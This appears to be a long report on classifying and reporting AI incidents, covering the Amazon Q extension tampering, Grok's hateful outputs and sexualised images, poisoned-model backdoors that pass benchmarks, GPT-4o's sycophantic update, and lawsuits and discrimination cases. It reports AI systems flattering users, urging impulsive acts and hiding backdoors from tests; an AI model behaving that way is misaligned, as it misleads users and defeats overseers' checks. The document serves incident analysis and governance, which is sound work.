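Amazon's cloud division, AWS, traced the change to an access token with excessive permissions. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that the intruder used the token to add malicious code, which the release process then included automatically. A syntax error stopped the code from running. AWS replaced the credentials, withdrew version 1.84.0, told customers to remove every copy of it, and released a clean version, 1.85.0. A companion AWS bulletin (2025) describes a weakness in its build service that could expose such access tokens.

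This was clearly tampering, and for Amazon it was a compromise, because the company had lost control over the instructions in its own product. For a customer who installed the extension, it looks more like a near miss, because the attacker's code was on the computer but didn't work. No safeguard prevented the harm, so the case deserves almost as full a report as a successful attack.

The classification changed as AWS learned more. In the first version of its bulletin, on 23 July, AWS said that someone had "attempted" an unapproved modification and that no end users were affected. Two days later it said that the extension had carried the malicious code to customers, so anyone who had recorded the event as a failed attempt would have needed to correct the record. Researchers later demonstrated a similar weakness in other Amazon repositories. AWS (2026) checked its logs and found that nobody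 else had exploited it, so that case remained a vulnerability.

### When a company approves the change

Grok's worst known episode of 2025 began with changes that xAI itself made. Czopek reports that over the weekend of 4 July, xAI instructed Grok in its public instructions not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks.

xAI blamed a different change, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). An update on the night of 7 July had unexpectedly brought back old instructions, including one to match the tone of the post that Grok was answering. If a post was hateful, Grok was therefore more likely to reply in kind. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot.

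The public instruction was plainly authorised, so it was not tampering. The update is less clear, because xAI's own staff released it but apparently didn't expect it to include the old instructions, so one could argue that nobody had authorised those lines. But it seems better to call this a faulty release, like the vendor's search update that left out the client label, since there is no sign that the person who released it lacked authority. It was still an integrity failure in the broad sense, because the system was running under rules the company hadn't meant to use.

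A register that listed only tampering would include the May episode and omit the July one, which probably did more harm. Stricter approval could have prevented the May change, but the July update needed better testing before release.

### Stolen weights

Stealing a copy of a model's weights compromises confidentiality but does not alter the developer's model. The model gives the same answers as before and still passes every integrity check, so investigators have to look for the theft in storage access logs and records of large outgoing transfers.

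A developer cannot undo the theft of a model. It can change its passwords and release a new model, but the thief keeps the old one and can train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. If the thief then distributes the altered copy under the developer's name, anyone who downloads it has a tampered component, even though the developer's own file is intact.

CoSAI puts theft in the same category as extraction, in which someone reproduces a proprietary model by reverse engineering it, but the two need different evidence. Someone who imitates a model by collecting its answers may never touch the weights, so the evidence is in the pattern of queries. The law is also uneven. California's SB 53 counts a theft of weights only if it leads to death or injury, whereas the EU's Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches.

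### What can prove that something changed

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file. The common SHA-256 method produces 256 bits however large the file, and changing a single character in the file gives a very different hash. If the hash of a model's weights matches the one the developer recorded in April, the file is almost certainly identical to the April version.

A matching hash shows only that a model file hasn't changed since the developer hashed it. An attacker could post poisoned documents in January, and a developer could train on them in March and hash the finished model in April. Later checks of the unchanged file would still match, because the backdoor was already in it when the developer computed the hash.

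A digital signature adds evidence of who approved a file, but it has a similar weakness. Amazon's own release process distributed the malicious prompt, so a customer who checked that version 1.84.0 came from Amazon would have been falsely reassured. A hash is still useful after a malicious file has been discovered. AWS published the hash for 1.84.0, which lets customers search for copies of that version. Krawczyk and colleagues propose a wider collection of such indicators for datasets, models and other AI components, along with ways to find new files that resemble known malicious ones.

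Hashes are less helpful for agent memory, which is meant to keep changing, so the operator needs a log of each write and its source. For prompts and filters, the best evidence is a change record with the old and new text, the author, the approver and the time. The record must also match what was running. xAI began publishing Grok's prompts after the May incident, but Willison found that a sentence xAI blamed for the July episode didn't appear in the published history. He recommended updating the public copy automatically whenever a new prompt goes live.

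Outsiders often have even less information. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta provided no transparency about their leading models' system prompts. Anthropic published its prompts and logged changes to them, though not for customers who use its models through their own software.

Behavioural tests can show what a change did. After the July episode, xAI repeatedly altered Grok's instructions and compared the answers until it had identified the lines that caused the behaviour. This works well for prompts because engineers can swap one version for another in minutes and ask the same questions again.

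Testing works poorly for a backdoor whose trigger nobody knows. The largest poisoned models that Hu and colleagues trained averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, against 58.3% for the clean model, so the scores did not reveal a problem. They recommend checking an agent's commands before they run, which can stop a harmful action whatever caused it. If a check catches something, investigators can determine whether the cause was in the training data only if the developer kept a list of the documents it trained on, with a hash for each. The poisoned text may be years older than any surviving log.

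## Harmful outputs and harmful automated decisions

An AI system can also cause harm when nobody has tampered with it. Its files may match every recorded hash and its operating rules may be the approved ones, but it can still give a wrong answer that somebody acts on, as happened with the pressure-cooker burn.

### Output, decision and harm

An investigator of such a case needs to distinguish what the system produced, what somebody decided because of it, and what happened to the person affected. A bad output may cause no harm because its reader spots the mistake. If the reader relies on it, any harm that follows may still have another cause.

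Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit filed in October 2026 by the parents of a woman with epilepsy. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the medicine that was keeping her alive. On their account, the schedule was the output, taking less medicine was the decision, and her death was the harm. In Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a man alleges that inaccurate medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. His decision to wait is harder to prove because waiting leaves few records.

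An automated system's output can itself be the decision. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) describes an algorithm in Arkansas that set home-care hours for people with disabilities. Many recipients lost hours although their needs had not changed. The algorithm handled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy incorrectly, which produced wrong results for more than 19% of beneficiaries. Neither the state agency nor the vendor found the errors until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software.

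In other systems, a person reviews the output before it leads to harm. A testing company used voice recognition to look for stand-ins in an English test that immigrants to the UK had to pass. According to Hoffmann, the software flagged 97% of the recordings, and staff who reviewed them declared more than half of those tests invalid. The government then cancelled visas and began deportations. The reviewers could have stopped this, but the software still contributed to it, just as an agent contributes to the harm when a person approves its bad proposal.

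### What counts as a malfunction

Under the AI Act, a serious incident has to begin with an "incident or malfunctioning" of an AI system, and the Act defines neither word. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes a malfunction as any function that does not perform as intended, or a failure to achieve the performance stated in the provider's technical documentation. It describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance. The draft makes no strict distinction between the two, and it gives the same examples for both:

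- misclassifications
- significant drops in accuracy
- temporary downtime
- unexpected behaviour

Misclassifications, drops in accuracy and downtime are different kinds of event. A misclassification is a single wrong output, while a drop in accuracy is visible only across many outputs. During downtime the system produces no output, but this can still hurt a patient if a hospital relies on the system to pick out urgent cases.

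Hoffmann uses the term "integration harm" for the bad side effects that a working AI system has where it is installed. Chicago's police adopted a gunfire-detection system that led to about 70 dispatches a day. An evaluation found that officers then arrived at emergency calls more slowly and were less likely to make an arrest. That could have happened even if every alert had been correct. The OECD's definition covers harm from the "use" of an AI system, so it can include such a case, but the Commission's draft probably does not.

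### Direct and indirect causation

Under the draft's test, an incident or malfunction is a cause of harm if the harm "in its concrete form" would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it. Lawyers call this the "but for" test. DLA Piper's *European Commission seeks feedback on draft guidance on serious AI incidents* (2025) presents it as the test for direct causation, but the draft seems to apply it to indirect causation too.

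Indirect causation means the harm is a secondary effect. In the draft's examples, a doctor makes a wrong diagnosis because software misread a scan, or misses an illness because software rated the patient as low risk. A lender refuses a loan because of a wrong credit score, and an employer never considers good candidates because software rejected them for their gender or ethnicity. The AI system still counts as a cause in each example, even though someone else acts on its output.

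The draft limits this to systems used for their intended purpose or misused in a "reasonably foreseeable" way. It excludes incidents caused by unexpected user errors. A provider might argue that a doctor who trusts a bad reading has made such an error. That argument would contradict the scan example, and trusting software too much is one of the most predictable mistakes a user can make.

The medical examples are a better guide to causation than to reporting, because the draft limits a provider's Article 73 reports to infringements of fundamental rights if the AI system is itself a medical device. It is also unclear when the reporting duty starts. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the duty the same starting dates as the deferred high-risk requirements. That would remove the mismatch between their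 dates, but a central bank's information page can't settle the question.

### False information: the Air Canada ruling

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the lower fare within 90 days. Air Canada's policy did not allow claims after travel, and the airline refused to refund him.

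In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (February 2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found that the airline had made a negligent misrepresentation through its website chatbot and ordered it to pay about C$812, including C$650.88 in damages. Air Canada had argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. It also pointed out that the reply linked to the correct policy. The tribunal rejected both arguments because the chatbot was part of the airline's website and a customer had no reason to check one page against another.

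The evidence for each step was unusually good. Moffatt had a screenshot of the answer, the ticket recorded his decision, and the difference in fare measured his loss. The tribunal accepted that he would not have flown at the last minute if he had known he would have to pay full price, which satisfies the "but for" test.

Like the pressure-cooker burn, the Air Canada case falls outside the GDPR and NIS2, and probably outside the AI Act's reporting duty. The OECD's definition might cover it, if losing money counts as harm to property. It isn't certain that this was an AI incident, because Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked, and the chatbot may have followed a script.

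An operator that receives such a complaint should search its logs for other customers who received the same answer, because many of them would have accepted the refusal and never complained.

### Conversations linked to self-harm: the Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they allege that OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. In a post the same day about safeguards it hoped to improve, OpenAI acknowledged that they could become less reliable in long conversations.

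The output in this case is a long exchange, not one false statement. An investigator needs the whole exchange, because excerpts could show only the worst replies or only those that recommended getting help. The investigator also needs to know which model version wrote each reply and which safeguards were active.

Causation is the main dispute. In its answer to the complaint in November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. It said that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and it blamed his misuse of the product. Suicide usually has several causes, and nobody can rerun events without the chatbot. However, the "but for" test doesn't require a sole cause, and the words "in its concrete form" mean that a death can count even if the person might have died later in another way.

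The argument about misuse seems weaker under the Commission's draft, which excludes only use that the provider could not reasonably foresee. OpenAI had evidently foreseen conversations with users in distress, because it had built safeguards for them. ChatGPT is probably outside the high-risk rules, but the draft is still a useful comparison.

The Raines' standard for a defect also differs from the one in the Commission's draft. As *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains, the Raines argue that ChatGPT did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. The Commission's draft refers to what the provider intended and documented. A provider can write modest documentation more easily than it can lower its customers' expectations.

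The case is now one of twelve suits against OpenAI that a San Francisco court coordinated in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about harming themselves. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reports that the motion for coordination discussed eight of the suits, five of which, including *Raine*, concern deaths of people aged 16 to 48. Coordination determines how the suits proceed before trial and does not decide whether ChatGPT caused any of the deaths.

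*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI separately on 14 October 2026, and that private plaintiffs filed five complaints the same week. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the plaintiffs, announced three new suits that week, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

An incident register needs to include alleged harms before these courts rule on them. The AI Incident Database accepts alleged harm, and an operator can do the same by opening a case when it receives a credible report, preserving the conversation and marking the cause as disputed. Some of the injuries the plaintiffs describe are psychological. Under the Commission's draft, these would count as serious harm to health if a disease prevents someone from carrying out significant activities, including daily ones.

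### A faulty update: GPT-4o in April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, and OpenAI later wrote that it had also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version of the model the next day. The rollback took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

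OpenAI attributed the problem to several training changes that had each looked helpful. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often like agreeable answers, and OpenAI thought the new reward had weakened the one that had kept sycophancy in check. The update did well in automated tests and in trials with a small group of users. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company released the update.

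This was a malfunction under the Commission's definition, because the model did not behave as OpenAI intended. Whether it was a serious incident is much less clear. OpenAI identified no harmed user in its accounts of the release, though a company would struggle to find one among hundreds of millions of conversations. The OECD would probably call the release a hazard. It resembles a near miss that ended because people complained, so it deserves a full report.

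No single conversation could have proved the fault, since the earlier version also flattered people sometimes. The fault was that it happened more often.

Adam Raine died on 11 April, two weeks before the GPT-4o update, so the update can't explain his death. The lawsuits concern GPT-4o more generally. If their allegations are correct, the problem was in the product's design, and the rollback did not remove it.

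### When an expected error rate becomes an incident

Every large decision system makes mistakes, so an operator needs a way to tell ordinary mistakes from a new fault. Suppose a lender's AI system decides 10,000 loan applications a month, and testing has shown that it gets 2% wrong. The expected number of errors is 10,000 × 0.02 = 200 a month. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation, which measures how much the monthly count normally varies, is √(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 14. About 95% of months should have between 172 and 228 errors.

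One month the lender counts 260 errors. That is more than four standard deviations above the average, and a system with a true error rate of 2% would reach it in about two months in 100,000. Something has almost certainly changed. An update may have damaged the model, or applicants may have started sending a kind of payslip that it reads badly. The 2% estimate may instead have been too low from the start.

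Accuracy has fallen from 98% to 97.4%, which means about 60 more people get a wrong decision every month. The Commission's draft does not give a figure for a "significant" drop, and a manager might dismiss this one as trivial.

An alarm set to go off above 228 errors would do so by chance about once every four years. Raising the limit to 242 would make false alarms extremely rare, but the lender would then miss a rise in the true error rate to 2.3% in about four months out of five.

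Counting errors is a bigger difficulty, because the lender learns about an error only if somebody rechecks the decision, and rechecking 10,000 files is expensive. If staff check a random sample of 1,000, they should expect 20 errors, with a standard deviation of 4.4. The new fault would raise the expected count to 26, which is within normal variation, so they would probably miss it.

Suppose there are exactly 200 errors in a month, and one of them is refusing a loan to a woman who qualified for it. No statistical alarm goes off, because the system is working as well as it ever has. But the refusal makes her lose the flat she was about to buy, and her loss is just as large even though the lender had predicted that about 200 applicants would get a wrong decision.

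It seems better to count a misclassification as a malfunction even when the system achieves the accuracy stated in its documentation, such as 98%. The Commission's list of example malfunctions includes misclassifications and makes no exception for expected ones. Its first definition of malfunction gives some support to the opposite reading, that a system performing as documented has not malfunctioned. But under that reading, a provider could treat any number of injuries as normal operation by publishing the error rate in advance.

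A definition that looked only at individual cases would also fail, because nobody can tell which 60 of the errors in the month with 260 are the extra ones. If an update caused the extra errors, the chance that it caused any particular error is 60/260, or about 23%. Every applicant's case would therefore fail a test that required the update to be the more probable cause, even though the update had almost certainly harmed dozens of applicants.

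Definitions therefore need both an individual test and a statistical test. Under the individual test, an incident is any wrong output or decision that leads to a harm on the list, whatever the overall error rate. Under the statistical test, it is a rise in errors clearly above the expected range, even if nobody has yet reported harm. A severity threshold would keep the individual test from producing too many reports for the lender to handle, because most wrongly refused applicants will borrow elsewhere and only cases as serious as the lost flat would count.

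The UK voice-recognition system would almost certainly have failed a statistical test, because nobody could have expected 97% of candidates to cheat. In Arkansas, the warning came from individual recipients' complaints, but the agency and vendor still missed the fault. The lender should also count errors separately for different groups of applicants, because an unchanged total can hide discrimination.

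The statistical test can detect a change only in something the operator measures, and OpenAI was not measuring sycophancy when it released its update.

### Harm that the user intended

Suppose a chatbot writes a convincing fake bank letter for a fraudster, and another AI system writes a working password-stealing program for a hacker. Both systems did what their users asked, so it seems odd to say that they failed.

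The OECD's definition covers harm from a fraudulent letter written with an AI system, because the use of the system led to the harm. The AI Act is harder to apply. The Commission's draft describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance, and a well-written letter is not one. But if the developer trained the model to refuse such requests, its failure to refuse is a malfunction. Whether there was a malfunction therefore depends on the developer's own rules, as it did in McGregor's distinction between misuse and security incidents. The draft also covers foreseeable misuse, and developers can easily foresee fraud.

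There is a reasonable case for leaving out systems that did what the user asked. A fraud committed with a word processor is not counted as a software incident. The developer may also have nothing to fix because, as Hoffmann points out, a model has no access to a user's intentions, and a safeguard strict enough to block every fraudulent email would also block many honest ones.

The best reason to count harmful outputs as incidents is that the developer can often see evidence of misuse that the victims can't. Hoffmann cites reports by Microsoft and OpenAI that state-sponsored hackers from four countries had used ChatGPT for phishing. Each target would have seen only a plausible email. A developer that finds the accounts behind such emails can close them and warn the people affected.

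It seems best to record deliberate misuse as an AI incident when the harm would not have happened in the same form or on the same scale without the AI. Using AI to clone a person's voice and deceive her bank would count, but using it to correct the spelling in a threatening letter would not. The record should state whether a safeguard failed. Analysts should count misuse separately from malfunctions, since a rise in fraud doesn't show that a model has become less reliable.

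Some cases may combine misuse with a failure of the AI system itself. A woman has sued OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged it. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI replied that it could not have known what the shooter planned, and that it had no duty to warn in a way that could have prevented the attack. A court could accept these arguments about liability without deciding whether the case belongs in an incident register. To decide that, an investigator would need to know what ChatGPT wrote and how it affected the shooter's actions. The case was misuse if ChatGPT only supplied facts on request, and also a system failure if it encouraged him.

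A register that required a malfunction would also leave out products that their makers designed to do harm, such as apps that turn ordinary photographs into fake nude images, because these cause harm when they work as intended.

### How often systems fail, and how often people attack them

Hoffmann sorted a random sample of 200 records from the AI Incident Database by the cause of harm. AI failures, including errors, bias and declining performance, contributed to 89 of them, more than any other cause. Another 48 could have been either misuse or harmful design; the public information did not show which. Most of the attacks on AI systems in the database were experiments that led to no real-world harm.

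Huwyler (2025), in *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*, classified 133 records from the same database. The paper's methods section reports that unreliable outputs and bias were the most common failures, while academic research often concentrates on attacks. The detailed results are different:

| Category in Huwyler's results | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
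| Misuse | 81 | 61% |
| Unreliable outputs | 36 | 27% |
| Supply chain | 7 | 5% |
| The other six categories together, including bias | 9 | 7% |

Bias therefore accounts for at most nine records, and the results do not support the statement that it was among the most common failures. The paper's methods also describe a period from 2019 to 2025, while its results cover less than six months of 2025.

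Whether unreliable outputs outnumber attacks depends on what counts as an attack. Huwyler's misuse category combines prompt injection and jailbreaks with deepfakes and disinformation, and the paper doesn't give separate figures. Without the misuse records, there are 36 records of unreliable outputs and at most 16 of attacks, counting all the supply-chain records and all nine remaining records as attacks. If most of the misuse records were prompt injections or jailbreaks, attacks would outnumber unreliable outputs.

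Attacks and failures are more evenly split in records about agents. In Kumar and colleagues' registry, attacks and attempts seen in the wild slightly outnumber failures with no adversary, so it is too early to say that failures are more common than attacks for every kind of AI system.

All these figures also reflect what gets into the news. The AI Incident Database relies on journalists, and Hoffmann warns that it contains too many striking cases and too few dull ones, such as a scheduling program that makes shop workers' hours unpredictable. Huwyler similarly suggests that the count for bias is low because companies often keep such failures to themselves. The records also vary in scale, from a single fake recording to a risk score that courts applied to thousands of defendants.

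This could leave out a lot. The fictional lender made 260 wrong decisions in one bad month, and newspapers would probably have reported none of them. By comparison, the whole database gained 279 incidents between the start of 2025 and Hoffmann's report that October.

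## Infringements of fundamental rights

An AI system's decision can be accurate by the operator's own measure and still violate somebody's rights. Suppose the lender's AI system refuses an applicant partly because people in her postcode default more often. If most of them belong to an ethnic minority, the refusal may be unlawful discrimination, even though the lender would not count it as an error. The third kind of harm in the AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers such cases.

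### What the Act's wording covers

The Act refers to "the infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". According to the European Commission's draft guidance, these are the rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Because the wording is about obligations, an investigator has to identify a rule that somebody broke, such as an article of the GDPR or of an equality directive. EU directives prohibit racial discrimination in employment, benefits and services, but their ban on age discrimination covers only work and training. A health insurer whose model treats pensioners unfairly may therefore break only national law, in which case the incident would fall outside the Act's wording.

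Most of the Commission's examples concern discrimination. In one, an electricity system cuts off low-income areas first when power is short. In another, which also involves privacy, an insurer's tool infers genetic conditions from people's pharmacy purchases and raises their premiums. The right to a fair hearing is at stake when an authority accuses someone of fraud because of a score they can't inspect. A moderation system that deletes lawful posts in one language can infringe freedom of expression, and fake sexual images violate dignity.

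### How large and how serious

The Act sets no severity requirement for infringements of rights, but under the Commission's draft, a provider has to report an infringement only if it significantly damages people's Charter rights and does so on a large scale. The Commission says authorities would otherwise receive many reports that need no action. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) takes this to exclude one-off and minor violations. Taylor Wessing (2025) describes this part of the reporting duty as one of the most challenging.

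The draft's legal argument for the threshold is weak. The argument is that the wording must be narrow because Article 73 applies only to serious incidents, but the Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to any of four harms, including infringements of fundamental rights. The OECD's definition of a serious AI incident requires "a serious violation of human rights", so EU lawmakers could have written the same requirement into the Act. Still, a company that follows the Commission's final guidance is unlikely to be fined for doing so, so the threshold may matter more in practice than the Act's wording.

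The draft doesn't say how many people must be affected for the scale to count as large. Suppose 300 small employers use the same recruitment software, and it rejects women at all of them. Each employer sees perhaps a dozen rejections, while the software's provider could see thousands. Employers that use a high-risk system must inform the provider when they identify a serious incident, and the draft gives them 24 hours to do so. But if each employer looks only at its own dozen rejections, it may decide that the scale is too small to count, and the provider would then never receive the reports that would reveal the pattern. The employers' duty is also deferred until December 2027, according to *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (Hennis, 2026).

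The threshold matters most in sectors with their own reporting rules, such as banking, where Article 73 adds only a duty to report infringements of rights. A narrow reading of this category therefore removes most of a bank's duty under the article.

### Equality bodies and data-protection authorities

The first report goes to a market surveillance authority, which may have more experience with product safety than with discrimination. Under Article 73, as published by the Future of Life Institute, that authority must pass any report about rights to the national bodies that enforce those rights.

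These usually include an equality body, which helps people who complain of discrimination and can investigate employers and public offices. They also include the data-protection authority, which can demand records, impose fines and order an organisation to stop processing personal data. Both can request the documentation that the AI Act requires providers to keep. Both can also act on complaints, so they may learn of a problem before the provider does.

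### Patterns without a moment of failure

An infringement of fundamental rights can consist of thousands of decisions that each look reasonable, so it may have no single date, unlike a burn or a deleted database. A reviewer who opens one refused loan application might find a short credit history, a postcode with many defaults and no mention of ethnicity. The disadvantage to an ethnic group appears only when somebody compares outcomes between groups, which an applicant can't do because she sees only her own refusal.

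The lender may not be able to do it either, because few lenders record their customers' ethnicity and the GDPR restricts the collection of such data. The AI Act allows the use of this data to detect bias in high-risk systems, under strict conditions. Even with the data, the cause may remain unclear. The European Commission gives this as a reason for the Act. It says it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision, so it is hard to tell whether someone was unfairly disadvantaged when applying for a job or a benefit.

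The draft's examples of possible serious incidents include a lending model that "embeds postcode as a feature" and systematically rejects people from minority neighbourhoods. If the lender chose to use postcodes, however, the model performed as intended and doesn't fit the draft's description of a malfunction. The example is a better guide than the description, because under the description a company would have to report discrimination it caused by accident but not discrimination it built into its model.

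### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays childcare allowances to parents in advance and may later reclaim them. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to choose which applications to check. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that the model learned from correct and incorrect past applications, then gave new ones a risk score. An official reviewed the applications with the highest scores but received no explanation of the scores. One indicator that raised the score was not having Dutch nationality.

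The damage came from what officials did after the scoring, not from the score itself. They could stop payments during a review, and they often reclaimed the whole year's allowance over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. Many families ended up owing tens of thousands of euros. Officials first estimated that about 26,000 parents were affected, and the compensation scheme has since recognised more than 40,000.

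The model was only one reason families were treated this way. Investigators also targeted everyone who used certain childcare agencies, whatever their scores. The "but for" test would therefore attribute some families' losses to the model and others to human suspicion or harsh recovery rules, and for many families the cause would be hard to determine. This makes the scandal a less clear example of AI harm, though the model is still relevant.

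It took years for the harm to be recognised. In 2014 the authority stopped payments to about 300 families who used one agency, and parents began to complain. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer in the benefits department, wrote an internal memo concluding that the department had acted culpably in that case and should compensate the parents. Her superiors did not follow the advice, and the memo became public only in 2020. The National Ombudsman criticised the department in August 2017, but the treatment of many other families became known only after further work by journalists and members of parliament.

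In July 2020 the Dutch data-protection authority found that the tax authority had used nationality data unlawfully and in a discriminatory way, and later fined it €2.75 million. In its December 2020 report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), a parliamentary committee concluded that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The committee criticised parliament and the administrative courts as well as the tax authority. The government resigned the following month.

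Data-protection law was useful here because the EU's racial-equality directive excludes different treatment based on nationality. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the equality body, later compared parents by origin rather than nationality. In 2022 it found enough evidence to presume discrimination against parents of foreign origin, so the tax authority had to prove otherwise in individual complaints.

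Under the AI Act, a system that decides who gets public benefits is high-risk. The tax authority would probably have been both the provider and the user of its system, so it would have had to report its own incident.

### What a selection-rate ratio can show

Comparing approval rates between groups can reveal a pattern that no individual file shows. Suppose a lender approves 500 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 300 of 1,000 from group B. The approval rates are 50% and 30%, so group B's rate is 0.6 times group A's.

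Guidelines that US federal agencies adopted in 1978 for hiring and promotion generally treat a ratio of selection rates below four-fifths (0.8) as evidence of adverse impact. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb for deciding what to examine, and even in the United States a ratio below 0.8 doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. A presidential order of April 2025 told federal agencies to give low priority to cases that rest on unequal effects.

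Chance can produce a ratio of 0.6 in a small sample. If each group had only 20 applicants, with 10 approved in one and 6 in the other, the gap could easily be luck. With 1,000 applicants in each group at the same approval rates, the gap would be about nine standard errors wide, so luck would not be a realistic explanation.

There may be an innocent reason. Suppose the lender offers small loans, which it approves 60% of the time, and large ones, which it approves 20% of the time:

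| Loan | Group A | Group B | Approval rate in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 450 of 750 approved | 150 of 250 approved | 60% in both |
| Large | 50 of 250 approved | 150 of 750 approved | 20% in both |
| All | 500 of 1,000 approved | 300 of 1,000 approved | 50% and 30% |

The lender treats the groups identically for each kind of loan, and the whole gap arises because group B asks for large loans more often. An investigator should still find out why, because if the lender's website steers people in group B towards large loans, the discrimination happens at that earlier step.

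A ratio close to 1 can be misleading too. Suppose a benefits office flags 1% of citizens and 3% of foreign residents for a fraud check. The shares not flagged are 99% and 97%, a ratio of 0.98, which passes the four-fifths test. But a foreign resident is three times as likely to be investigated. For a system like the Dutch one, the rates to compare are the shares of each group that are flagged.

EU equality law has no general four-fifths threshold. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. A lender might justify a ratio of 0.6 by showing that its criteria predict repayment and that less harmful criteria would not suffice, while another lender might fail to justify a ratio of 0.85. Refusing one person a loan because of her ethnicity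 is direct discrimination, regardless of the ratio.

The 0.6 figure can still have a legal effect. If the statistics and other facts are strong enough for a court to presume discrimination, the lender has to prove that there was none. The lender should therefore investigate as soon as it sees the figure and keep the data that would explain it.

### Grok's sexualised images

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of X could ask the chatbot Grok to alter photos of real people, and it undressed them or put them in sexual poses. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more, citing the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. The original photos were ordinary ones that people had posted online, according to Privacy International's *Collateral Damage*. No security measure failed, so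 this was not a personal-data breach, although it abused personal data and violated the privacy and dignity of the people shown.

Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X in January. Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). X responded that users who made illegal content with Grok would face consequences. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

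By mid-October Ofcom was deciding whether X had met its legal duties. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Grok had still produced sexualised images when users explicitly said the subjects had not consented. A regulator can therefore learn of a problem almost immediately and still take most of a year to decide.

The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that Grok was either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have assessed it.

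EU lawmakers also amended the AI Act to ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The ban took effect in December 2026. The same amendment, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the duties for high-risk systems. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), an analysis by a network of digital-rights groups, calls the amendment a rollback of safeguards "before they even apply". Vergnolle questions whether adding provisions is the best approach when regulators could enforce the existing ones more vigorously.

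It is unclear whether this was a serious incident under the AI Act. An image generator is probably not a high-risk system, so Article 73 would not apply. The separate reporting duty for the most advanced general-purpose models might apply, and it uses the same list of harms. The number of images would satisfy any test of scale. But Vergnolle argues that Grok lacked guardrails by choice, because its makers had removed them or never built them. On a strict reading of "malfunction", a developer would have to report an incident if its guardrails failed, but not if it had built none. Covering harm from the use of a system, as the OECD does, avoids that result.

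The case also shows a weakness in the Commission's scale test. If a pupil had used Grok to make one sexual image of one classmate, the interference with her rights would have been grave but not large-scale. It would make more sense to report an infringement if it is grave for one person or significant for many.

### Courts or incident teams

Many lawyers would object to asking an incident team whether fundamental rights have been infringed. Whether a rule is discriminatory depends on its aim, the alternatives and how a court balances them. Engineers have no training in such questions, and their employer has an interest in the answer. A report could also have serious consequences before any judge hears the case. Latham & Watkins point out that authorities may order measures within seven days of a report, including a recall or withdrawal from the market.

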